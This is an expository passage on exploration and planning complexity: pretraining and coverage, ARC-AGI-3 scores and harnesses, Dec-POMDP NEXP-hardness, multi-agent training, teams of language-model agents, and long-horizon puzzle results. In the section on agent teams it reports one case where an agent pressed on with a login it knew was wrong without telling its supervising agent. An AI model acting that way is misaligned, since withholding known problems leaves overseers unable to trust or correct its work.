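A language model trained on large amounts of text does not begin by acting at random. Suppose an agent facing the 20-position lock has read enough about similar locks to press the right button with probability 0.9 at each position. It gets the whole sequence right with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so it needs about eight episodes on average instead of a million. With 40 positions it needs about 68. But the number of episodes still grows exponentially with the number of positions, and with 200 positions the agent would need about 1.4 billion.

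Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi analysed this effect in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025). Their learner can draw samples from a pretrained model and has to find a better policy from feedback on answers. The important quantity is coverage, which measures how much probability the pretrained model already gives to good answers. If the model gives a good answer once in a thousand tries, the learner needs roughly a thousand samples to see one.

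They proved that in this framework poor coverage puts a lower limit on the running time of any algorithm, but not on the amount of feedback it needs. The model may need only a few judgements of its answers to learn what is good, but it still has to generate an answer worth judging. They also gave an algorithm that is efficient in both running time and feedback when coverage is good. It uses extra computation to sample from the pretrained model and narrow down what to explore.

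Under further assumptions, a learner that can explore from the middle of an answer needs good coverage only for each next piece of text, not for the whole answer. On the lock with 200 positions, such a learner can find the correct presses one at a time instead of having to get all 200 right in one attempt. This takes about 222 presses if each press has a success rate of 0.9.

Pretraining is therefore consistent with the lower bounds, which assume that the agent starts with no information about which sequence is right. A pretrained model does have such information whenever the task resembles its training data. Part of the work was done during training, and the people who wrote the training text did most of the trial and error behind the knowledge. If the right sequence is random, like a lock code drawn by lot, pretraining cannot improve on guessing.

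### Games with hidden rules

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests how well models explore when they do not know the rules. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation published it in March 2026 and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each environment is a small turn-based game on a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the option to select a cell. Nobody tells the player the goal or what the actions do. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

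The score depends on how many actions a model takes. A model that finishes a level in ten times as many actions as a typical successful human earns (1/10)², or 1%. The foundation stops a model at five times the human number, and finishing at that limit would earn 4%. Thinking does not count as an action, so the benchmark comes closer to measuring sample complexity than computation. To exclude games that an agent could win by luck, the designers accepted a level only if random play solved it at most once in 10,000 attempts. They exempted some opening levels, which are meant to be easy, and random play wins the first level of one public game once in 355 attempts.

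When ARC-AGI-3 launched, people could solve every environment. The best frontier model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50% in the ARC Prize Foundation's revised figures of April 2026. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* had earlier reported a best score of 0.37%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

Scores then rose quickly. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto's post on the blog The Algorithmic Bridge, gives 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under one set of test conditions and 99.9% under another.

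The two sets of conditions differ in the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's actions back to the game. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and between turns it keeps only the notes that the model chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations. The table gives Astra's score at each level of reasoning effort and the total cost of the run to the nearest thousand dollars.

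| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

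With the Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none, far above its best result on the Standard harness. The gap therefore seems to come mainly from what the model can carry over from earlier turns. The agent has to infer a game's hidden rules from its history, so a harness that discards part of that history makes the problem harder in the same way that limiting a policy's memory does.

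OpenAI had already made this argument for GPT-5.6 Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had passed the first level. With retained reasoning and compression, Sol solved all six levels. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores come from different harnesses. On a like-for-like basis, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a large improvement in a few months.

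Harnesses can also contain human knowledge about particular games. Before the launch, the foundation tested one that researchers had built around three public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that scores achieved with such harnesses reflect their designers' insight, and it kept them off the official leaderboard. The Provider Adapter's features, by contrast, are not specific to these games.

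At maximum effort with the Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that it wrote down the rules it inferred in a compact notation of its own and planned with them. Once an agent has a correct model of a game, it only has to plan. In a separate test where it could run code, Astra built maze solvers and other search programs for individual games.

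The lower bounds for exploration do not apply to these games, because their designers made them learnable. The rules draw on a few ideas that people acquire early, such as objects that persist, symmetry, gravity and characters that pursue goals. Each level also gives visible feedback before the end. An agent that starts with these ideas has far fewer possibilities to consider than one that treats every sequence of clicks as equally likely. ARC Prize notes that the environments are deterministic, have closed-ended goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

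Some of the effort may have moved into training. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that developers could train on millions of generated puzzles similar to those of the two earlier ARC benchmarks, so that the test puzzles would no longer be new to the model. Something similar may have happened with the ARC-AGI-3 games. Opus 5 was the first model Anthropic could have developed with the published format in mind, though the company has not explained the improvement. On Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, its gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8.

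## Several agents with separate information

The agents described so far act alone, but the robots of a football team or the controllers of a power grid have to act together while each sees only part of the situation. The standard model of such problems is the decentralized POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. At each step, all the agents choose their actions at the same time. Their combined actions determine the reward, which they share, and the probabilities of the next state. Each agent then receives its own signal. The agents may agree on their policies beforehand, but each policy can use only the signals its own agent has received.

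*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) proved that finite-horizon planning in this model is NEXP-complete even for two agents, provided the horizon is shorter than the number of states. For one agent with hidden states, the same problem is PSPACE-complete.

### What the other agent may have heard

*Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents* (Seuken and Zilberstein, 2005) describes the two-agent tiger game that Nair and others introduced in 2003. Each agent can listen or open a door, and each gets its own observation. The agents share all rewards and penalties but cannot tell each other what they heard.

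Suppose both agents listen once and each reading is independently right 85% of the time. An agent that hears "left" gives the left door a probability of 0.85. The other agent also heard "left" with probability 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745. If so, the two readings together would justify a belief of 0.97, which is enough to open the door. If not, they cancel out and leave a belief of 0.5. Neither agent can tell which case it is in.

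For one agent, a belief about the state summarises everything useful in the past. In a team, each agent also has to predict what the others will do, which depends on the signals they have received and on what they expect their partners to do. Seuken and Zilberstein discuss a model in which agents hold beliefs about each other's beliefs. This nesting has no end, so an agent can only approximate its best action. Stopping at a fixed depth makes the calculation finite, but the agent may then mispredict a partner that reasons one level deeper. Seuken and Zilberstein knew of no compact summary that could replace the full history of signals.

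### Counting pairs of policies

Without such a summary, a policy must specify an action for every possible history of signals. With two possible signals and three decisions, there are 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 histories, so an agent with two actions to choose from has 2⁷ = 128 policies. Seuken and Zilberstein give the counts for two agents.

| Steps | Histories per agent | Policies per agent | Pairs of policies |
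| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 | about 1.07 billion |
| 5 | 31 | about 2.1 billion | about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |

A computer that evaluated a billion pairs per second would need about 146 years for five steps.

The number of policies alone does not explain the difficulty. A single controller that saw both agents' signals and chose both actions would have four possible signals and four possible actions at each step. Over three steps it would have 4²¹, or about 4.4 trillion, possible policies, far more than the 16,384 pairs. Its planning problem is still in a lower complexity class, because it can work out the best continuation after each history separately. Separate agents cannot divide the problem this way.

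In a one-step game, two agents each see a private coin toss and answer yes or no. They win if their answers match, except when both coins show heads, when the answers must differ. Someone who saw both coins could always win. To win in the three cases with at most one head, the separated agents must always give the same answer, whatever their coins show, and then they lose when both coins show heads. If one agent changes its answer to heads, the team wins that case but loses when only that agent's coin shows heads. The agents can therefore win at most three cases in four, and a planner can find this out only by considering all their answers together. In a longer problem, the number of answers that must be considered together grows exponentially with the horizon.

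### Two agents questioned about one tiling

The easier half of the NEXP theorem is showing that the problem is in NEXP. A pair of policies can be written as a table with at most exponentially many entries, so a computer can check a proposed pair in exponential time. To prove the other half, that the problem is NEXP-hard, Bernstein and colleagues used a tiling problem. Its input gives the side length n of a square board, a set of tile types, and rules about which types may lie next to or above each other. The question is whether tiles can fill the board without breaking a rule, with a given type in one corner.

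Because the input gives n in binary, 31 digits can specify a board with sides of 2³⁰ squares, or about 10¹⁸ squares in total. The rows can represent successive moments of a computation and the columns its memory cells, so a legal tiling can record a computation that runs for exponential time. *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Allen, 2015) notes that the tiling problem is merely NP-complete if the input writes n in unary, with one mark for each unit.

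The reduction turns a tiling problem into a Dec-POMDP with two agents. The process draws two squares at random and reveals one to each agent, bit by bit. Each agent then names a tile type for its square. The agents lose a point if they name different types for the same square, if they name types that break a rule for neighbouring squares, or if both have the corner square and name the wrong type.

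If a legal tiling exists, the agents can agree on one beforehand and never lose. Otherwise, any strategy has some chance of losing. Each agent knows only its own square, so its answers amount to a fixed assignment of tiles to squares. If the two agents use different assignments, they will sometimes disagree about a square that both have received. If they use the same one, it must break a tiling rule somewhere, and the process may draw the squares where it does.

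Allen emphasises that the proof needs two agents who each know only one square. An agent that knew both squares could pass the test without a tiling, because it could name any type twice when the squares were the same and any permitted pair when they were neighbours.

The process must stay small, so it cannot store the two squares, which would take about 10³⁶ states on the board with 2³⁰ squares per side. Instead, after the agents name their tiles, it has them repeat the positions of their squares bit by bit. A small automaton compares the bits and determines whether the squares are the same or adjacent.

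To catch lies, the process keeps one randomly chosen bit of each position, and an agent does not know which of its own bits was kept. A position on this board has 60 bits, so an agent that misreports one bit loses a point with probability 1/60. Even a small chance of a penalty is enough to deter lying, because the question is whether the agents can be certain to lose nothing. The whole game takes 4 × log₂ n + 4 steps, or 124 for this board.

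Each agent also receives the bit that the process has kept from the other agent's position. With this and similar signals, the two agents' combined information always determines the exact state. A single agent with both sets of signals would therefore face an ordinary MDP, which a planner can solve in polynomial time, but dividing the signals between two agents raises the problem's complexity to NEXP.

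Theorists have proved that P differs from NEXP, so this hardness result, unlike the PSPACE result for one agent, does not depend on an unproved assumption. If EXP also differs from NEXP, as most theorists believe, every algorithm takes more than exponential time in the worst case. Seuken and Zilberstein conclude that optimal decentralized control is infeasible in practice, but this goes further than the theorem, which does not establish how hard the problems faced by teams of robots are.

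Planning for a team is undecidable when there is no fixed end, because it is already undecidable for a POMDP, which is a Dec-POMDP with one agent. Bernstein and colleagues point out that the problem is still undecidable even if the agents' combined signals reveal the state, since any POMDP can be given a second agent that sees the state but cannot influence anything.

Competition between teams raises the complexity further. According to Allen, Goldsmith and Mundhenk showed in 2008 that, for two teams of at least two agents each, it is NEXP^NP-complete to decide whether one team has policies that give each of its members a positive expected reward whatever the other team does. NEXP^NP is the class of problems a NEXP machine can solve if it can also get the answer to any NP problem in one step. Goldsmith and Mundhenk's proof needs at least two agents in each team, for the same reason as the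 tiling proof. Allen proved that the problem stays in this class, for teams of any size, if the first team only has to do well against opponents who also look after their own rewards.

### Close to optimal

Like the 1987 proof for one agent, the tiling proof leaves open whether good approximations are easier to find. On the large board, agents whose assignment broke only one rule would lose a point about once in 10³⁶ games.

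In *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* (2003), Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein modelled groups of agents as multi-prover interactive protocols, in which several provers answer a checker's questions but cannot talk to each other. They found complexity bounds that approximation cannot lower. Goldman and Zilberstein, in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), summarise the result as showing that even approximating the optimal solution remains in NEXP when the agents' combined signals reveal the state.

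The connection with such protocols explains why a large gap is possible. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in 1991 that every NEXP problem has a protocol with two provers, who can almost always convince the checker if the answer is yes and almost never if it is no. This is the two-agent counterpart of IP = PSPACE, which supplied the gap for a single agent.

*Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs* (2014) concludes that, if EXP differs from NEXP, no method that takes less than doubly exponential time can guarantee a bound on the absolute error of its solution for every problem. The existing methods that scale to large problems therefore have no guarantee of quality. They may still do very well on particular problems, but confirming this requires a separate calculation.

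### What lowers the complexity

If the agents can exchange all their signals at every step without losing reward, they share one history and a planner can treat them as a single agent. Seuken and Zilberstein summarise how the complexity of finite-horizon planning depends on what the agents see and whether sending messages reduces their reward.

| What the agents see | Messages cost something | Messages are free |
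| --- | --- | --- |
| Each agent sees the whole state | P | P |
| Their combined signals reveal the state | NEXP | P |
| Their combined signals leave uncertainty | NEXP | PSPACE |

Each problem is complete for the class in its cell. The results in the last column also assume that the agents' messages can express everything they observe and that the agents agree on what the messages mean. The input has to list every combination of actions. Ten agents with five actions each have about 9.8 million combinations, so a polynomial-time planner can still take a very long time when the team is large.

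Even a small penalty for sending messages brings the worst case back to NEXP. Goldman and Zilberstein found that adding communication with a penalty did not change the worst-case complexity of any class of problem they considered, because the planner must also handle problems in which the penalty is so large that the agents should never send a message. They also found that when agents can send messages directly, exchanging their signals is enough for optimal control, so the agents don't need a more complex language.

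The difficulty of planning also depends on how quickly agents share information. Bernstein and colleagues cite a tractable 1982 algorithm by Hsu and Marcus for agents that share state information at every step but may receive it one step late. A 1996 algorithm by Ooi and others handles agents that share this information every K steps, but the number of cases it has to consider grows doubly exponentially with K.

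Planning for a team is also easier when its members hardly affect each other, as with two rovers exploring different parts of Mars. Each rover's movements depend only on its own actions, and it knows its own situation but cannot see the other rover. Their tasks still interact through the reward, since two photographs of the same rock may earn little more than one, or much more if they can be combined into a 3D model.

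Goldman and Zilberstein proved that in such problems a rover can ignore its history and act on its current local state. It can't learn anything more about the other rover from its history, since neither affects what the other sees. With 50 local states and 20 steps, its policy needs 1,000 entries instead of one for each of about 2 × 10³² histories. A proposed pair of policies is short enough to check quickly, and the planning problem is NP-complete. It remains hard because the planner has to coordinate the two rovers' choices of sites.

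If the rewards are separate as well, each rover has its own MDP, and the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Goldman and Zilberstein also give a polynomial-time solution for independent agents that must jointly reach a single goal state, when all actions cost the same.

The restrictions have to be strict, however. According to Allen, many other proposed restrictions leave the problem NEXP-hard. A small change in a team's task can also end the agents' independence. In Goldman and Zilberstein's example, two rovers are independent until they can push the same obstacle from opposite sides. If they can switch on torches, what one rover sees may depend on what the other does.

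### Longer horizons without guarantees

Planners for general Dec-POMDPs have improved mainly by giving up optimality. Seuken (2012), in *Improved Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs*, reports that a method that limits how many policies it keeps in memory performs surprisingly well at long horizons, despite the problem's complexity. The improved version of the method also keeps the work from growing exponentially with the number of signals.

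A planner's score is hard to interpret without an upper limit on the best possible value, because comparing approximate planners with each other cannot show whether they all miss much better policies. Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024) therefore computed both a policy and an upper limit in *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\**.

To find policies, their planner lets each agent remember only its last few signals, at most three in the experiments. With two possible signals and a horizon of 100 steps, an agent remembering the last three signals needs 783 entries in its policy table instead of about 10³⁰. The planner fills in the entries one at a time, estimates the value of each partial policy from the next few steps, and discards unpromising ones to limit its running time.

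A second planner finds the upper limit by solving an easier problem in which the agents learn the true state every few steps. The extra information cannot lower the best possible value, so the best value in the easier problem is an upper limit for the original. The table compares the best policies from several planners with the best upper limits.

| Test problem | Steps | Best policy found | Upper limit | Largest possible shortfall |
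| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BoxPushing | 100 | 2,433.5 | 2,453.4 | 0.8% |
| Mars | 100 | 249.9 | 265.7 | 5.9% |
| Grid | 50 | 40.49 | 47.21 | 14.2% |
| Two-agent tiger | 100 | 170.9 | 206.4 | 17.2% |

In BoxPushing, the planner's three thorough searches together took about 400 seconds. An earlier exact method could compute upper limits for this problem only up to a horizon of 10. The larger shortfalls in the other problems may come from poor policies, loose upper limits, or both. Koops and colleagues found that long-horizon Grid was difficult for their planner because the best policies take actions that look bad in the short run. In the tiger game with 50 steps, better policies are known to exist if the agents remember four signals, but the planner could not find them among so many candidates.

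These problems are small and have few agents, and the BoxPushing result gives no guarantee for any other problem. It shows that remembering a few recent signals can be nearly enough for some teams, although the theorem covers problems in which the whole history matters.

### Training together, acting apart

Most work on training neural-network agents to cooperate uses centralized training with decentralized execution. During training, usually in a simulator, the learning program can use the full state and all the agents' signals. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own signals.

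Training the agents together does not avoid the NEXP theorem. The problem is NEXP-complete even though a Dec-POMDP planner knows the whole model and chooses all the policies together before the agents start. Training together is realistic because, as Goldman and Zilberstein observe, limits on sharing information rarely apply before the agents begin to act. It has the same benefit as other precomputation.

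Some training methods gain speed by restricting which team strategies they can represent. *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) trains a value estimate for each agent and combines them into one for the team. The combined estimate can never fall when an agent's own estimate rises, so if every agent picks the action with its own highest estimate, the team gets the combination with the highest combined estimate. But QMIX cannot accurately represent a reward like the one in the coin game when both coins show heads, because each agent's right answer depends on the other's.

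Researchers often test such methods on *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019), a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit and sees only what is within a fixed distance of it, while the training program may see the whole battlefield. QMIX learned to win many of these battles. However, *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) found that in many of them, even a policy that knows only the current step number can win a substantial share of the time. Such a policy ignores everything the unit sees, so these battles do not test how well agents cope with separate information. The new version randomises the units' types and starting positions.

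The card game Hanabi is a better test of this. Players see everyone's cards except their own and must play cards in the right order. They can communicate only through a limited number of hints about the colour or number of a teammate's cards, and through what their actions imply. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the game as a benchmark for this reason.

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hu, Lerer and colleagues studied two-player Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25. Agents that had trained together scored about 24 points. When the researchers paired agents from separate training runs of the same method, the average fell to about 2.5, because each pair had developed its own conventions for interpreting hints. They then changed the training so that agents could not rely on arbitrary conventions, such as giving one colour a special meaning.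 With this change and an additional training task, agents from separate runs scored about 22 points together.

Agents that score highly with their training partners have therefore succeeded at the kind of problem the theorem describes, in which the agents agree on their policies beforehand. Their score is near-optimal but not proven optimal, and the game has a fixed size. Cooperating with strangers is a different problem, and joint training can make an agent worse at it.

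In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five heroes fight each other. OpenAI's program OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, in April 2019, and then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public. The games used a restricted set of heroes. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a copy of the same neural network controlled each hero. The program had no separate channel for messages between heroes, but there was little need for one because teammates in the game share what they see, so the five copies received nearly identical information. The team's problem was therefore close to one with a single agent, whose main uncertainty was about the opponents.

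### Teams of language-model agents

Developers also divide work among several language-model agents. One agent may plan while others search the web, write code or check results. Each has its own instructions, tool outputs and conversation, so information is split among them even when one agent could have received all of it. The agents can write to each other in ordinary language, but messages use up tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), and an agent may leave out something another needs.

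*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identified 14 kinds of failure through a close reading of 150 records of teams of LLM agents at work. The failures fall into three groups: flaws in the system's design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. Independent annotators agreed closely on how to classify the failures, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers then applied the classification to more than 1,600 records from seven systems.

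In one case, a supervising agent told another agent to log in to a service with an email address. The second agent found in the documentation that the service required a phone number, but it tried the wrong login anyway without telling the supervisor. One message would have solved the problem. This failure has little to do with the theorem, which concerns agents that use all their information as well as possible. The study did not give teams and single agents the same tasks under the same conditions, so it shows how teams fail but not how much worse they do than a single agent.

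*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison by testing a single agent and four kinds of team in 180 configurations, using models from three developers and four sets of tasks. All of them had the same tools and token budgets. In the first kind of team, the agents worked in parallel without communicating. In the second, a coordinator assigned and checked their work, and in the third, they discussed it among themselves. The fourth combined a coordinator with direct discussion.

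| Kind of task | Kind of team | Performance relative to a single agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | with a coordinator | 80.9% better |
| Finding information on the web | with discussion among the agents | 9.2% better |
| Finding information on the web | with a coordinator | 0.2% better |
| Planning in a fixed sequence | every kind | 39% to 70% worse |

Financial analysis divides into parts, such as revenue and costs, that different agents can study at the same time. These tasks resemble the rovers' problem, where the agents hardly affect each other until their results are combined. The sequential tasks came from PlanCraft, in which an agent crafts items in Minecraft. Each step changes the materials available for the next, so every agent needs to know exactly what the others have done. The agents could have shared this information, but in this experiment every message left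 fewer tokens for the task.

Teams without communication amplified errors an estimated 17.2 times relative to a single agent, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. Using a team helped less, or hurt performance, once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. Better models may therefore gain less from teamwork on the same tasks, although harder tasks could give teams an advantage again. A statistical model based on the measurements predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, but it explained only about half of the variation in performance.

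Equal token budgets make the comparison fair, but they remove one of the main reasons for using a team. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic reported that a lead agent with several subagents outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test of research tasks. Such systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, so much of the gain may come from the extra computation. Anthropic also found that the approach suited searches that agents could run in parallel, but not most coding tasks, which had fewer independent parts and required agents to share more context.

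In principle, a team that shared every observation without overhead could always do at least as well as one agent, because it could copy that agent's policy. The losses on sequential tasks therefore come from the overhead of sharing information and from how the agents use it. A developer can avoid both problems by giving the whole job to one agent, as long as the relevant information fits in that agent's context.

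## Language-model agents on problems of increasing size

Even when all the relevant information fits in one agent's context, the agent may fail as the job grows. It may be unable to find a good sequence of steps among the many possible ones, run out of room while writing a long answer, or accumulate small errors. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes 1,000 steps without a mistake in about 37% of attempts, and 10,000 steps in about 0.005%.

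In all three cases the success rate falls as problems get larger, so a graph of success against size does not show the cause. The hardness theorems for planning are mostly about search. A short program can print a long answer, and checking each step can catch errors, but neither helps an agent that does not know which step to take.

The Tower of Hanoi is a useful test because it requires almost no search. The player has to move a stack of n discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten discs and 1,048,575 for twenty. Each move is easy to compute. The player moves the smallest disc on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and on the turns in between makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disc.

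### Apple's four puzzles

A dispute about this question began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. The paper tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length in writing before they answer, on four kinds of puzzle at increasing sizes. A simulator checked every move.

Besides the Tower of Hanoi, the researchers used a Blocks World puzzle and Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of n checkers swap sides in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. They collected 25 attempts per model at each size and allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

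On the smallest puzzles, versions of these models without the long working matched or beat the reasoning versions. The reasoning versions did better on medium puzzles, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on large ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five discs (31 moves) but began to fail at eight (255 moves). It could not solve River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Near the sizes where accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less working, although they had tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help with the Tower of Hanoi or Checkers Jumping. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

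Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, blamed the collapse on the design of the tests. At about ten tokens per move, a Tower of Hanoi solution for 12 discs takes about 41,000 tokens, and one for 13 discs no longer fits into 64,000. Models sometimes stopped on purpose and wrote that the pattern continues. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, so the test counted failures on puzzles that cannot be solved. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, four models did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for reliable statistics. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, also attributed the collapse partly to the experimental set-up.

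In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They pointed out that most failures had come much earlier. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed well before the token limit and suggests that the models chose to stop early. Stopping early would explain an incomplete list of moves, but it would not explain a wrong move around move 40.

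Accumulating errors explain more of the Hanoi results. DeepSeek-R1 solved eight discs in 18.2% of attempts, which implies it got each move right about 99.3% of the time. At the same accuracy it would solve nine discs about 3% of the time and ten discs about 0.1% of the time. In 25 attempts this would look like a sudden collapse, although the model would be no worse at any single move. Shojaee and colleagues argue that random sampling of tokens does not cause the collapse, because R1 still failed at eight discs when it always chose the most likely token. But this setting removes only the randomness, so if the most likely token is wrong, the model will make the same mistake every time.

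A constant error rate does not explain every result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi with ten discs but failed before move 50 with twelve. A constant rate also does not easily explain the failures on River Crossing with three pairs, which has a short solution. Six people and a boat, each on one of two banks, have at most 128 arrangements. A simple program can search them all instantly, but the models seem to have failed at this search. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare in training data.

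The Blocks World prompt asked for a solution with the fewest moves, which Lawsen notes is NP-hard to find in general. But the simulator accepted any correct solution.

### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used gpt-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs. Their system, MAKER, makes a separate call for each move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the new position. The prompt omits the earlier history, so the context does not fill up with old moves. *LEAD* (2026), which tests models on the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, describes this kind of isolation as a way to stop errors from building up in the context.

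MAKER asks for each move several times and accepts an answer once it is k votes ahead of any other. If the model is right with probability p, and all its errors are the same wrong answer, the vote picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If each vote is correct with probability 0.999, the chance of a million correct moves in a row without voting is less than 1 in 10⁴³⁴. Requiring the winning move to lead by two votes raises the chance to about 37%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%, with a little over three million calls in total. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a lead of four would be enough for a 95% chance of completing a billion moves.

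The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but some were not. A few positions had much higher error rates than the rest, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues found that very long or wrongly formatted responses were often wrong, so MAKER discards them and asks again. With this rule and a required lead of three votes, the system completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

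Small steps matter because two votes agree only if their whole answers match exactly. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves and the model got each move right 99% of the time, the run would cost about 23,000 times as much as with one move per call.

The run shows that accumulating errors need not limit a long task if software can split it into steps with checkable or repeatable answers. Meyerson and colleagues say it tests execution rather than insight, since they supplied the strategy and the division into steps. Voting works only if the model gives the right answer more often than any one wrong answer. In a hard search, the model may pick a wrong move more often than the right one, and adding votes then makes the system more likely to choose the wrong move. The team reports promising early results with a version that divides long multiplications into steps itself, but leaves open which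 important problems cannot easily be divided this way.

### Against dedicated planners

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested language models on problems that do require choosing among plans. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that the models could not have seen them in training. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, and some had plans of more than 1,000 steps. PlanBench, a standard earlier test for language models, used at most five blocks.

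The models received the formal description of each problem and had to write a plan without tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The researchers also made a disguised version of each problem by replacing the names of all actions, conditions and objects with random strings. The renaming makes no difference to a classical planner. The planners had 30 minutes per problem. A 2026 update to the study added Gemini 3.1 Pro.

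| Solver | Solved, normal names (of 360) | Solved, disguised names (of 360) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu and DecStar each won a track of the 2023 competition, so the best language model matched the best dedicated planners. No model had come close to them a few years earlier. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) reports that a language model trained to plan produced no valid plans for Blocksworld with disguised names. It tended to ignore the new names and answer with the original Blocksworld actions.

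Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure even when their names were disguised. But in the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems with disguised names than with normal ones, so memory of familiar domains cannot explain most of its success.

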